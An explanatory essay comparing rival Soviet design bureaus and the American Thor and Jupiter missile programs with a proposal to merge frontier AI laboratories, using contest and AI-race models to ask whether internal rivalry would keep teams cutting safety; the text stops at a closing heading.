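# Rival design bureaus and interservice competition inside state weapons programs

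## State weapons programs, rival teams and the question about AI laboratories

In a state weapons program, one government owns or pays for all the work on a weapon, or on the rockets and aircraft that grow out of weapons work. Such programs have often contained rival teams, separately led groups that answer to the same authority and compete for the same task, money or credit. During the Cold War, Soviet design organisations competed over missiles and over the rocket for landing cosmonauts on the Moon, while the American armed services competed over bombers and missiles. This history is relevant to a recent proposal that a government should merge competing AI companies into one project so that they stop racing each other.

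Rivalry in the Soviet Moon program can look odd from outside. On 14 November 1967 the Soviet government ordered flight tests of its Moon rocket, the N1, to begin in the third quarter of 1968, according to NASA's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), a history by Asif Siddiqi. On 17 November it approved further work on a second Moon rocket, the UR-700, which was even larger than the N1 and was meant to replace it. The designer, Vladimir Chelomei, had one year for this work, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *UR-700 rocket*. The N1 had not yet flown, but more than 500 organisations were working on it, as Siddiqi writes in *Fighting Each Other* (2014), and on 25 November, by NASA's account, the Soviets rolled a mock-up of it out to its new launch pad. The UR-700 would also have come too late to matter, because it was estimated to be six or seven years away and the Americans had already flown their own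 Moon rocket, the Saturn V, on 9 November.

The government had approved a year of development, not the building of a rocket, so Fourmilab's review of the NASA history slightly overstates the case when it treats the November decree as the height of absurdity and says it left the country with two incompatible landing programs. Still, one state owned and paid for both teams, and it did not choose between them.

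### Who does what in a weapons program

The principal is the authority that pays for the work and may direct, merge or stop the teams doing it, such as a president, a politburo or a company's chief executive. In the Soviet Union, the leaders of the Communist Party and the government shared this role. *A secret uncovered* (Siddiqi, 2004) explains that the decisions that set the course of the space program normally took the form of decrees signed by both the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers.

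The ministries stood below the leaders, and each ran the factories and institutes of one branch of industry. Nine of them made up the core of the Soviet military industry, and from December 1957 a Military-Industrial Commission coordinated their work. Design bureaus (OKB in Russian) were state organisations that designed weapons or spacecraft and built prototypes, each under a named chief designer. OKB-1, in a suburb of Moscow, had developed the first Sputnik under Sergei Korolev and was now responsible for the N1; Siddiqi compares it to a giant Western aerospace firm. Other bureaus and institutes specialised. The men who sat with Korolev on a Council of Chief Designers from 1946 worked on rocket engines, autonomous guidance, radio control, gyroscopes and launch complexes (Johnson 1995, *The Soviet Reach for the Moon*). The military was the customer for nearly everything and also operated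 the launch sites.

Some orders in this hierarchy began as proposals from below. The USSR Council of Ministers (1956) approved an artificial satellite by accepting a proposal from those who wanted to do the work: the Academy of Sciences, five ministries, a special committee and six chief designers, including Korolev. Korolev went further in 1960, when he and his associates drafted the decree for the N1. To win the leadership's approval, they included military uses such as "space battle stations", though senior officers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the branch that would have operated them, had no idea why they needed so large a rocket. A principal in this position has full legal power over its teams but depends on them to learn what is worth funding.

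In the United States, the president was the principal and Congress voted the money. The buyer of a weapon was usually a service, meaning a branch of the armed forces such as the Army, the Navy or the Air Force, with its own budget requests, staff and traditions. The services hired contractors, which were typically private companies with their own shareholders and could look for another customer if they lost a competition.

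Rivalry could therefore arise among sellers or among buyers. Soviet design bureaus competed to sell to a single state. In the United States, the armed services were buyers, and each defended its missions, the military tasks formally assigned to it that brought it money and status. Their contractors also competed to supply them. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* describes NASA as a centralised, top-down system and the Soviet space program as "a socialist version of a competitive market". That contrast is fair for Moon rockets but does not extend to American weapons, because NASA was a single civilian agency, while the Army, Navy and Air Force were three customers with separate plans. Siddiqi finds that Soviet designers behaved much as American companies do when they bid for a contract, exaggerating what their systems could do and promising very optimistic timetables.

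### Competition, duplication, parallel development and racing

These four things often occur together and are easy to confuse, but they have different causes, and only racing by definition involves a loss of safety.

Competition means that two or more teams seek the same task, money or credit, so when one team succeeds, another loses something. The Soviet Ministry of Defence sometimes arranged competition deliberately, giving several bureaus the same requirements and picking the best design. In September 1964 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, visited the Baikonur launch site and watched flights of two competing intercontinental missiles, Chelomei's UR-200 and the R-36 from Mikhail Yangel's bureau. He then ended the contest by cancelling the UR-200. According to RussianSpaceWeb, Khrushchev's son Sergei, who worked for Chelomei, was still puzzling over the choice in memoirs published in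 2000.

Duplication means paying two teams for much the same thing when one would have been enough. A few years after Leonid Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev, Chelomei and Yangel fought over the next generation of intercontinental missiles. Brezhnev could not decide between them and funded similar missiles from both, at a cost Siddiqi puts in the billions of rubles.

Parallel development also means paying for more than one team, but on purpose and for a technical reason: nobody yet knows which route to the goal will work. In March 1961 Korolev gave out competing contracts for the N1's engines. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, received money for engines that burned propellants storable at ordinary temperatures. Nikolai Kuznetsov, who had built aircraft engines and never a rocket engine, received money for engines that burned liquid oxygen and kerosene. Kuznetsov's engines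 began as what Siddiqi calls an insurance policy and had become Korolev's first choice by the end of the year. (Korolev, a subordinate of the state, was acting here as a principal towards his own suppliers. The word describes a relation, and one person can stand on both sides of it.)

Duplication can be hard to distinguish from parallel development by the accounts alone, since the state pays twice in both cases. RussianSpaceWeb's *An atomic Moon rocket* describes the UR-700 as a backup to the troubled N1, which would make it parallel development. Critics at the time said that it duplicated Korolev's work and overloaded resources that were already short. As a backup, it might have succeeded where the N1 failed, because it had different engines, different propellants and a modular structure. But a backup has to be ready when the first design fails, and the UR-700 still needed six or seven years.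 It could not have served the state's purpose of landing on the Moon before the Americans, and on that ground the critics seem to have had the stronger case.

Racing means giving up safety, testing or care in order to be ahead of a rival. Two bureaus can compete for the same contract without racing if both test their work thoroughly. The usual Soviet example of racing is the N1's 30-engine first stage, which its builders never fired as a whole on a test stand before launching it. Smithsonian magazine attributes the decision to skip this test to a lack of money and time, and only the lack of time can count as racing. All four launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed before the first stage had finished burning. In October 1967, a month before the Saturn V first flew, Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, suggested that the N1 might land two cosmonauts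 on the Moon on its first launch, with no test flight. This proposal was closer to pure racing, but Vasily Mishin, Korolev's successor as chief designer, thought it impossible, and nothing came of it.

In both examples the rival was the United States. Neither example shows whether Soviet teams also gave up testing to beat other Soviet teams, which is the question that bears on AI laboratories.

### The question about AI laboratories

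A frontier AI laboratory is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Several such companies compete, and each has a reason to develop new capabilities first. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note revised in March 2025, grants that this pressure could be strong enough to make them neglect safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, commonly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) One proposed remedy is a merged project, a single government-led effort that would absorb a country's competing laboratories. The reasoning is that it would have no domestic rivals to race.

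One of Forethought's several doubts about this is that there could still be some racing between teams within a single project. The note makes the point in a single line and gives no example. If the remark is right, a merger would produce relocated racing, meaning racing that continues between teams, agencies or contractors after their parent organisations merge. If it is wrong, a merger would remove at least the domestic part of the race.

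State weapons programs are the obvious place to look for evidence, but the comparison has two limits. First, Soviet design bureaus were state bodies throughout the Cold War, so they can show whether a single owner prevents racing, but not what happens when a government takes over private companies that have been hostile to each other for years. Second, each superpower had a foreign rival the whole time, which makes it harder to tell whether foreign or domestic competition caused a program to rush. A merged American project would also have a foreign rival, China, so in that respect the comparison is closer.

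For any one program, the choice between removal and relocation depends on whether rivals persisted, whether they cut safety to get ahead, and whether the principal could stop them.

Rivals persist if separately led teams keep competing for the same task under the same principal, which does not always happen. The Soviet atomic bomb project had almost limitless resources, the close involvement of the security services and, at least until the late 1950s, no significant competition. Siddiqi regards it as the exception among large Soviet projects, but it shows that a state can run an enormous weapons program without rival teams inside it. Such cases are evidence for the removal of rivals.

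Where rival teams persisted, that proves only that there was competition. Relocation requires that somebody dropped a test, shortened an inspection or overrode a warning to get ahead of another team under the same principal. That motive is hard to establish, because engineers also skip tests when money has run out, when a foreign power is ahead, and sometimes to meet a symbolic date. *Challenge to Apollo* describes Soviet designers aiming for a flight around the Moon by November 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution. When several of these pressures act at once, the case is weak evidence for relocation, even if the safety failure was terrible. It is also a mistake to count waste as racing. Two teams that carefully build the same missile cost the state a great deal of money, but they are evidence that competition can survive under one owner without turning into racing.

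Events have to show whether the principal could stop its teams, since on paper it always can. A stop counts if the team ceased the work and did not resume it under another name or for another customer. If rivals cut safety and the principal halted them before harm followed, single ownership gave the state a remedy that it lacks over independent companies. If they cut safety and the principal could not halt them, the race had moved inside the state program. Many cases will fall in between, with less racing than separate owners would have produced but still some.

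Chelomei's earlier lunar project shows that the answer can be mixed. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, when Khrushchev approved Korolev's plan for a landing in August 1964, he also gave Chelomei a parallel project, the LK-1, to send two cosmonauts around the Moon. A year later a government commission inspected both bureaus and found the LK-1 badly behind schedule. On 25 October 1965 the leadership ended work on the spacecraft by a decree "On Concentrating the Forces of Design Organizations", and assigned Korolev to build one that would fly on Chelomei's rocket. The LK-1 stayed cancelled, but five days before the decree, according to RussianSpaceWeb, the minister over both men had allowed Chelomei to begin the preliminary design of the UR-700.

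## Why teams under one owner still compete

The decree of October 1965 cancelled Chelomei's LK-1 spacecraft but did not close his design bureau, which still had a staff, a chief designer and a need for something to build. Rival teams would similarly remain after a merger of AI laboratories. A government could take ownership in a day, but merging the teams' interests would take longer. Each team would still want to survive, its leader would still have a career to make, and its engineers would still believe in the design they had spent years on.

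Studies of bureaucratic politics explain why such interests persist among people who serve the same government. They do not settle whether a few teams inside one project would compete more or less intensely than several separate companies, but economists' models of contests can help answer that question.

### What officials want

*A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) defines a bureau as a large organisation that has mostly full-time members, hires and promotes people on some assessment of their performance, and produces output that mostly has no market. The lack of a market matters most for weapons. A government cannot use profits to choose between missile designs, as a car maker can with its models, so a design team depends on its superiors' opinion of it. A merged AI project would fit the definition less neatly if it went on selling models to the public, because sales would give the principal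 an outside measure of each team's work.

Downs sorted officials by their loyalties. Climbers want power, income and prestige for themselves, while conservers want security and convenience and therefore dislike change. Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy, as the American officer Billy Mitchell was to military aircraft. Advocates are loyal to an organisation. They judge fairly between proposals inside it but take its side against outsiders. Only statesmen are loyal to the nation as a whole, and Downs thought they also enjoy power.

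A change of owner might broaden an advocate's loyalty, though it does not turn a zealot into a statesman. Downs said an advocate's organisation could be as small as a university department or as large as the whole US Defense Department, so engineers from rival laboratories might come to see the merged project as their own side. This is probably the best hope for a merger under his theory. It would take time, because Downs held that changing people's deep goals is hard and risky, and that bureaus therefore prefer to recruit people who already share their goals. If AI laboratories have recruited this way, a merger would bring together staffs chosen for different convictions.

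He also expected each bureau to claim a "territory" of policy, defend it and try to expand it. The boundaries never settle because the bureaus' work overlaps, and a struggle that looks like petty jealousy may be a rational defence against uncoordinated decisions by others. He thought that bureaus rarely disappear, and that as they age their officials put more effort into keeping the organisation going and less into doing its job well.

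All this gives reason to expect that rival teams will persist, but much less reason to expect them to race. A bureau full of conservers is more likely to be slow than reckless. Downs came closest to a claim about safety when he proposed that officials' biases lead bureaus to choose policies that take too little account of uncertainty, especially when rushed. But he thought the same biases make policies more conservative, so even this proposal does not clearly imply racing.

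These are hypotheses. Downs was condensing a manuscript of about 180,000 words into a short conference paper, and he left out the supporting argument. He published the full theory in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). He did not think officials are purely selfish. Sandford Borins objects to an obituary that described all five types of official as governed by self-interest, since only five of the nine motives Downs listed were purely selfish.

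If officials have such different loyalties, a government's decision need not follow anyone's plan. Halperin argues in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* that a seemingly deliberate move towards another country may be a shaky compromise between rival parts of the government. Brezhnev's decision to pay for similar missiles from both Chelomei and Yangel fits that description well.

The American armed services kept competing after Congress put them all under one secretary of defense in 1947. Huntington (1961), in *Interservice Competition and the Political Roles of the Armed Services*, described the conventional view of his day, that competition between the services damaged economy, efficiency and central control, and that the remedy was further unification, possibly even a single uniform. He suspected that this view was wrong about both the damage and the remedy. Between the world wars,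 he observed, a service in a political fight usually faced civilians, such as pacifists or people who wanted to save money. The rivalry between services that worried his contemporaries arose after 1945. This timing is only weak evidence that a common superior fails to end rivalry, because the same years brought nuclear weapons and larger peacetime budgets, which gave the services more to fight over. Huntington also noted that reorganisations in 1949 and 1953 had both claimed to establish the secretary's full authority. In 1958 Admiral Arthur Radford was still urging Congress to strengthen it by law.

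Teams under a common superior can also compete too little. The Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight* summarises the argument of Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He believes that after a 1986 law strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the services learned to present a united front, which kept civilians from playing them off against one another. He would prefer more rivalry. Teams under one owner may therefore fight or collude, and in both cases their interests still differ from the owner's.

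### How hard rivals compete

A model named after the economist Gordon Tullock quantifies the intensity of competition. Several rivals want one prize of value V. Each decides how much money or work to spend, and loses what it spends whether or not it wins. In the simplest version, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total spending. *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests* gives a rival's payoff as this chance multiplied by V, minus its own spending.

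Suppose one team spends x and all the others together spend Y. Its expected gain is V·x/(x + Y) − x. One more unit of spending adds V·Y/(x + Y)² to the value of its chance, and the team stops when this gain has fallen to 1, the cost of the unit. With n equal rivals, Y is (n − 1)x, and the condition gives

x = (n − 1)V/n²

for each rival and (n − 1)V/n for all of them together. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no rival could do better by changing its own spending alone.

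| Situation | Rivals | Prize | Each spends | All spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 4 | 100 | 18.75 | 75 |
| Merged project, internal prize unchanged | 2 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Merged project, internal prize halved | 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Merged project with a lone team | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the prizes. Total spending falls in every merged case. But when two teams compete for the full prize, each spends a third more than a separate company did, because an extra unit of effort moves the odds further against a single opponent. Each of the two teams spends more than a separate company did whenever the internal prize is worth more than 75. For a given prize, total spending depends on the number of teams, not the number of owners. If the government bought all four companies and kept them as four teams competing for a prize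 of 100, they would still spend 75 in total.

The size of the internal prize is hard to estimate. Hausken (2016) lists research budgets and promotions among what people compete for in such contests, and a merged project would offer both. The prize might shrink, because the losers would keep their salaries and share some of the credit. It might also grow, because a team that loses inside the country's only project cannot take its idea to another investor.

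The model's general form also includes a number, R, for how sharply the result responds to spending. The table assumes that R is 1. Within limits, equilibrium spending rises in proportion to R. At R = 1.5, two teams competing for a prize of 100 spend 37.5 each, for a total of 75, the same as the four companies in the table. So a principal who compares designs carefully and leaves little to luck could undo the whole reduction in effort that a merger seemed to bring.

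People in laboratory experiments often spend more than the equilibrium amount, according to studies cited in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests*. Overconfidence may be one reason, but its effect depends on the number of rivals. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), each player overrates the effect of its own effort by some factor, and effort falls as that factor rises beyond n − 1, where n is the number of players. With two teams, any overconfidence reduces effort, because each team believes it is already ahead and relaxes. With four teams, moderate overconfidence raises it. If every team thinks its work counts double, four rivals spend 96 in total and two spend about 44. Given how optimistic Siddiqi found Soviet chief designers to be, this is an argument for fewer teams.

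The effort teams put into competing does not necessarily reduce safety. A team can compete by working longer, courting ministers, or testing its design more thoroughly than its rival does. Nor is the effort necessarily wasted, since one example in the survey *The theory of contests* treats it as labour that adds to a common output.

### When cutting precautions helps a team win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race in which teams get ahead by giving up safety. Each team has a capability c (its skill at building AI) and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the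 race, and a team gains little by cutting precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams' safety levels also depend on what they know about each other's capabilities and their own. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or 1 (full safety) if that figure is higher. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins and needs to take only enough risk to keep the runner-up from challenging it. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow.

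Putting µ = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity | Four teams | Two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 | 75% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 80% | 67% |
| All capabilities | 1 | 80% | 67% |
| No capabilities | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 0.5 | 68% | 56% |
| All capabilities | 0.5 | 61% | 42% |

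Nobody has measured µ or e for real laboratories, so the rows are useful for comparison, but the percentages are not forecasts. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Knowledge increases it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues, and teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both µ and enmity are low, as the last two rows show, but not at full enmity.

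Fewer teams mean less risk throughout the table, but the paper finds an exception when skill matters more and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 0.6 per cent with four teams and 2.1 per cent with two. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. A merger would then increase the danger, though from a very low level.

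Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. However, their model assumes that merged groups become one team, and it is disputed whether real laboratories would.

After a merger, the teams would also soon learn who is ahead, because they would share managers, computers and progress reports. Suppose four companies at full enmity know no team's capabilities, and the risk is 75 per cent. If a merger leaves three teams that know everything about one another, the risk is still 75 per cent, and if it leaves all four, the risk rises to 80 per cent. AI laboratories already learn a good deal from each other's released models and published test results, so the actual change would be smaller.

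Enmity is the most uncertain of the three. Armstrong and colleagues name joint projects as one way to reduce it, and if a disaster would be a catastrophe for everyone, it is hard to believe that many engineers would prefer it to the success of another team under the same owner. But a chief designer might mind a rival's success as much as a lesser disaster, such as a failed test launch of his own rocket, since he could lose the program either way. The model would then predict that teams race when they risk only ordinary accidents, even if they would cooperate to prevent a catastrophe.

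A merger would barely change µ, which depends mainly on the technology. However, a principal could favour technical approaches in which cutting precautions saves little time.

### Ranking colleagues against each other

How much colleagues mind each other's success depends partly on how their employer rewards them. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) analysed firms that pay by rank. In their simplest case, two workers compete, and the one with the higher output receives W1 and the other W2, whatever the margin. Output depends on a worker's investment in skill and on luck. Each worker invests until the marginal cost of skill equals (W1 − W2)·g(0), where g(0) measures how likely the two are to have nearly equal luck.

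Effort therefore depends on the gap between the prizes, while their general level affects only whether people enter the contest. When luck varies widely, g(0) is small and a given gap produces less effort. Lazear and Rosen use the effect of the gap to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president of a company, though his skills do not. The prospect of the higher salary has kept him and his colleagues working for years.

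Paying people by how they rank against each other makes sense when it is easier to see who did better than to measure what each person produced. Governments that buy weapons are often in this position because, as Downs argued, without a market they can compare two designs more easily than they can value either one.

Rank depends on the difference between two outputs, so a worker gains as much by lowering a colleague's output as by raising their own. Lazear pointed this out in 1989 and argued that firms may do better with a narrower pay gap where workers can hinder one another. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a laboratory experiment, found more effort and more sabotage when the pay gap was wider. Participants sabotaged each other less when the instructions called it "sabotage", so the pay gap was not the only influence on their behaviour. Evidence from real organisations is very scarce, and the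 experiment cannot show how often engineers would hinder colleagues on a project they care about.

A merger would at least give rival teams more opportunity to undermine each other. Separate companies can hire away each other's staff, but a team in a merged project might also help decide how much computing power its rival receives, or review its rival's safety tests. A harsh review could be an honest warning or an attempt to win, and the owner would have trouble telling which.

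When an employer rewards people by rank, they can gain by hindering their colleagues. Lazear and Rosen point to an alternative in which the employer pays a bonus to everyone whose output exceeds a fixed standard. This gives people the same incentive to work as competing against an opponent does, and nobody gains by hindering a colleague. But the employer has to be able to measure output against the standard, and employers rank people because that is difficult.

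### What the models leave out

The calculations above include no foreign rival, and adding one makes a merger look less effective at reducing spending. If four domestic companies and one foreign competitor contest a prize of 100, each spends 16 under Tullock's formula, so the domestic companies spend 64 in total. If the domestic companies merge into two teams, they spend about 44 in total. If they merge into one, it spends 25, whereas it would spend nothing without a foreign rival. Each merged team spends more than each company did before, about 22 with two teams and 25 with one, and internal rivalry isn't needed to explain the increase.

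Lazear and Rosen's model also leaves out patrons, the senior politicians or officials who protect a team and win resources for it. Patrons raise a team's chance of winning without improving its design, and the team spends part of its effort keeping their support. For an engineer without such connections, a rival's patron weakens the reward for good work, much as luck does in the model. Khrushchev's son worked for Chelomei, an advantage other bureaus could not match through technical effort.

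For a merged project, the most important omission from the contest model and *Racing to the Precipice* is a principal who can intervene. Both take the number of teams and the size of the prize as given, but a government could change them. It could cancel a team, divide the credit, or refuse to select any design that had skipped its tests, which would remove much of the reward for racing. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A principal may also keep two teams on purpose so that they develop designs in parallel.

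Downs proposed as a law that unrestrained conflict at one level of a hierarchy shifts power upwards, presumably because quarrelling subordinates need someone to settle the matter. This is one reason to expect that a principal would have the chance to intervene. Competing companies have no common superior with a comparable power to cancel their work. But Downs also expected officials to distort the information they send up and the orders they pass down. These distortions often accumulate from level to level and give too favourable a picture to the people at the top, who therefore need duplicate sources of information that bypass the levels in between, even if these look inefficient. A rival team can be one of these sources, since it has a strong incentive to report a test that the other team skipped.

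## Unclear missions and duplicate programs: the Thor and Jupiter missiles

Charles Wilson, the American secretary of defense from 1953 to 1957, could cancel a team, a power that the contest models leave out. In 1955 the Army and the Air Force both asked to build a missile with a range of about 1,500 miles, and he approved both. The Air Force's missile became the Thor and the Army's became the Jupiter. Over the next two years, Wilson restricted the Army to short-range missiles, the Army court-martialed one of its colonels, and a committee failed to merge the two designs. Both missiles then went into production.

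This unplanned contest grew from rules that divided up military work before anyone knew what a long-range missile would be for.

### A weapon between artillery and aircraft

Those rules assigned missions mainly by where each service fought. *Whose Role is it Anyway?* (Deveraux, 2021), a thesis by a US Army major, traces them from 1947. At Key West in the spring of 1948, the service chiefs and James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, made the Air Force responsible for strategic air warfare and gave the Army "primary interest in all operations on land". They also listed "collateral functions", in which one service would help with another's work, as when naval aircraft supported troops. That August, at Newport, Rhode Island, they agreed that exclusive responsibility for a field did not "imply preclusive participation", so the other services could still work in it. Forrestal wanted to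 reassure the Navy that the Air Force would not monopolise nuclear weapons, but the wording left every mission partly open to every service.

A long-range missile did not clearly belong to either land or air warfare. To an artillery officer it was a shell with a longer reach, and to an airman it was a bomber without a pilot. Michael Armacost, who wrote a book about the Thor and Jupiter dispute, *The Politics of Weapons Innovation*, observed that missiles had characteristics of both and "implied no obvious jurisdictional assignment". (Trefz, in *My Review of Michael H. Armacost's The Politics of Weapons Innovation*, finds that Armacost leans towards the Air Force in places but is mostly unbiased.)

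The services had argued over missiles before the Air Force became independent. In 1946, according to a U.S. Department of Defense history, the Army's air arm wanted exclusive control of missile development, while the Navy and the Army's leaders preferred a national program. By 1948 the services had 35 different guided missiles in development. The board that was supposed to coordinate this work relied on part-time committees that met an average of five days a year. The Army told its members in advance what position to take.

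In 1950, a research group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that the Air Force would lose 30 to 50 per cent of its bombers in an attack on the Soviet Union. Missiles now looked like another way to deliver nuclear weapons, and the service that controlled them could expect a larger share of the budget.

### Agreements that both services could sign

In March 1950 Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson approved a division of missile work that the Joint Chiefs had proposed. The Army received responsibility for ground-launched missiles that would "supplement, extend the capabilities of, or replace the fire of artillery". The Air Force received responsibility for those that would supplement, extend the capabilities of, or replace its aircraft. Both services could develop missiles to replace the aircraft that supported troops. The agreement set no limits on range, although the secretary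 of the Air Force had just argued that anything beyond 500 miles belonged to his service. A year later the Air Force chief of staff tried unsuccessfully to have Army missiles confined to within 50 to 75 miles of the front line.

The word "extend" suited the Army because nobody had specified how far. Its planners expected nuclear weapons to spread armies over a much deeper battlefield, and they wanted to hit distant targets without depending on the Air Force. So they planned missiles for three levels of command, with the longest-range category covering 150 to 750 miles.

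In January 1953 the Army asked to buy the Navy's Regulus, a missile with a 500-mile range. The Air Force objected that a weapon with that range could not count as artillery. Wilson, newly in office, referred the matter to the Joint Chiefs, who split. He then left it to his director of guided missiles, who refused the purchase, saying the Regulus was unfinished. The refusal did not decide which service could own a 500-mile missile, and Wilson did not mention missiles when he revised the Key West agreement in March 1954.

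The Joint Chiefs tried again in November 1954, with an agreement that let the Army develop missiles for use against tactical targets in the zone of its combat operations. The agreement defined neither "tactical" nor the zone, and again set no range. Deveraux treats such wording as a failure to put the Defense Department ahead of the services. That criticism is fair, but the vagueness also helped the chiefs reach the unanimity they sought, since a precise rule would have gone against one of the services. General Maxwell Taylor, who joined them in 1955, recalled their tendency to "sweep controversial issues under the rug".

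### One requirement and two programs

In March 1954 President Eisenhower asked a group of scientists how the United States could guard against a Soviet surprise attack, hoping for advice free of service interests. They formed the Technological Capabilities Panel, led by James Killian, which reported in February 1955. The panel recommended giving the highest priority to intercontinental missiles (ICBMs). It also recommended developing an intermediate-range missile (IRBM), which could be ready sooner and could be launched from land or ships.

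The Army asked its rocket engineers at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, led by Wernher von Braun, what they could do. In June von Braun offered the Defense Department a missile with a range of 1,000 miles, and in July one with a range of 1,500. The longest range the Army had said it needed was still 750 miles. General Matthew Ridgway, its chief of staff until June, had preferred to extend the existing Redstone missile's range to 500 miles, but Taylor, his successor, pressed for the larger project. Deveraux finds that the Army could explain why long-range missiles would be useful but not why it, rather than the Air Force, should have them. The Army seems to have had a skilled team before it had a need for the missile, much as Chelomei's bureau had engineers who needed something to build.

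Wilson was reluctant to build the missile. In August 1955 he told the National Security Council that big rockets cost at least twice as much as a plane and could be used only once. His department had five options, including a by-product of the Atlas, the Air Force's planned ICBM. Grimwood and Strowd's *History* of the Jupiter (1962), the Army's own, partisan account, reports that Army experts thought the by-product a poor choice, partly because they did not expect the Atlas to be ready until 1965. The Air Force declared the Atlas operational about six years earlier than that, in September 1959, according to GAO's *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), an audit for Congress. The Thor was largely an Atlas by-product. The Air Force also proposed breaking up von Braun's team and dividing its members among the services, but the Army refused.

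On 8 November 1955 Wilson approved two programs. IRBM No. 1, the Thor, went to the Air Force. IRBM No. 2, the Jupiter, went jointly to the Army and Navy, both as a missile for ships and as a land-based alternative to the Thor. The land-based version seemed to add little cost, because engineers would have to test a ship's missile on land anyway. But Wilson did not say whether the Army or the Air Force would operate it, which the Army's *History* calls the one major question left.

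On 1 December Eisenhower raised the IRBM to the same priority as the ICBM, and on 21 December he approved the two programs "with some qualms". He told Wilson that he suspected the services' arguments had delayed the decision since August, and that he expected more of the same. He agreed because Wilson assured him that the programs would bring the benefits of competition without interfering with each other. It was still undecided which service would operate the missile, and the first to have a working one would have the better claim, so both teams had a reason to hurry.

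### The two missiles and their teams

Major General Bernard Schriever ran the Air Force's program from offices near Los Angeles. A private engineering firm directed the technical work, and other companies built the parts. The Air Force had cut the levels of official review for ballistic missiles from 42 to 10, according to Cleary's *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 1*, an Air Force unit history. Schriever's team fixed the Thor's requirements early and developed the missile and its support equipment at the same time. Major General John Medaris ran the Army's program from Alabama, where the government's own engineers built and tested the early missiles. The Air Force Association, a civilian group of Air Force supporters, mocked this as a "hand-made, hand-loaded, hand-fired muzzleloader approach", according to the October 1957 newspaper report *U.S. Missile Programme*.

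The two missiles were very similar, as figures from GAO show:

| | Thor | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|
| Developed from | Atlas ICBM | Army's Redstone missile |
| Airframe contractor | Douglas | Chrysler |
| Length | 65 feet | 60 feet |
| Weight | 110,000 pounds | 110,000 pounds |
| Required range | 1,500 nautical miles | 1,500 nautical miles |
| Main engine thrust | 150,000 pounds | 150,000 pounds |
| Nose cone | Copper, absorbs heat | Coating that wears away in the heat |
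| Launch attempts to May 1958 | 14 | 8 |
| Full-duration flights | 4 | 4 |
| Explosions on the launch stand | 4 | 0 |

The required range equals about 1,700 statute miles. Spaceline's *Thor Fact Sheet* lists the Thor's range as 1,976 miles, but both missiles were designed to meet the same requirement. The Army maintained that the Jupiter was also highly mobile, which would have mattered to troops in the field, but in 1960 the plan was to launch it from fixed sites above ground, like the Thor.

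### Attempts to end the rivalry

Wilson finally ruled on the mission on 26 November 1956. He gave the Air Force operational control of all land-based IRBMs and limited the Army's ground-to-ground missiles to 200 miles, to curb interservice rivalry, according to Time's *The Big Miss in Missiles* (1957). But he let the Army continue developing the Jupiter while his department evaluated it. The Army was now, in the words of its own *History*, "developing a missile that it could not employ". In December the Navy left to build its own missile, Polaris, which removed the main argument for a second program, but the Jupiter team kept working.

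Wilson's order settled who would fire the missiles but not who would build them, so the teams still had a reason to compete. Time described the Army's missile officers as "bristling furiously". The Army court-martialled Colonel John Nickerson for his part in leaks about Air Force missile programs, as Trefz notes. The trial did not change the Army's position, and in 1957 it formally asked for an exception to the limit on its missiles.

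In August 1957 Wilson, about to retire, ordered a committee to merge the Thor and the Jupiter into one missile. According to Time, its members were Schriever and Medaris, who led the competing teams, and William Holaday, Wilson's assistant for guided missiles. The Army's *History* records that the two sides produced thousands of pages comparing the missiles "from every angle conceivable", and that the deadline of 15 September passed. The committee never agreed. The Air Force Association claimed that Wilson had earlier chosen the Thor and then backed down under criticism inspired by the Army, but GAO mentions no such choice.

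The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. Wilson's successor then ordered both missiles into production, although both were still in development. The Air Force had to pay for both and help the Army prepare the Jupiter for service. This took considerable work because the Army had never received authority to develop the missile's operational ground equipment. The Army's rocket team later moved to NASA.

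Britain received four squadrons of 15 Thors, 60 in all, which went on alert between June 1959 and April 1960. Italy received two squadrons of Jupiters and Turkey received one, for a total of 45 missiles. The Air Force withdrew the Thors between November 1962 and August 1963 because, as Cleary explains, other weapons could do their job. The first Thors had gone on alert only three months before the Atlas became operational.

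### Waste or insurance

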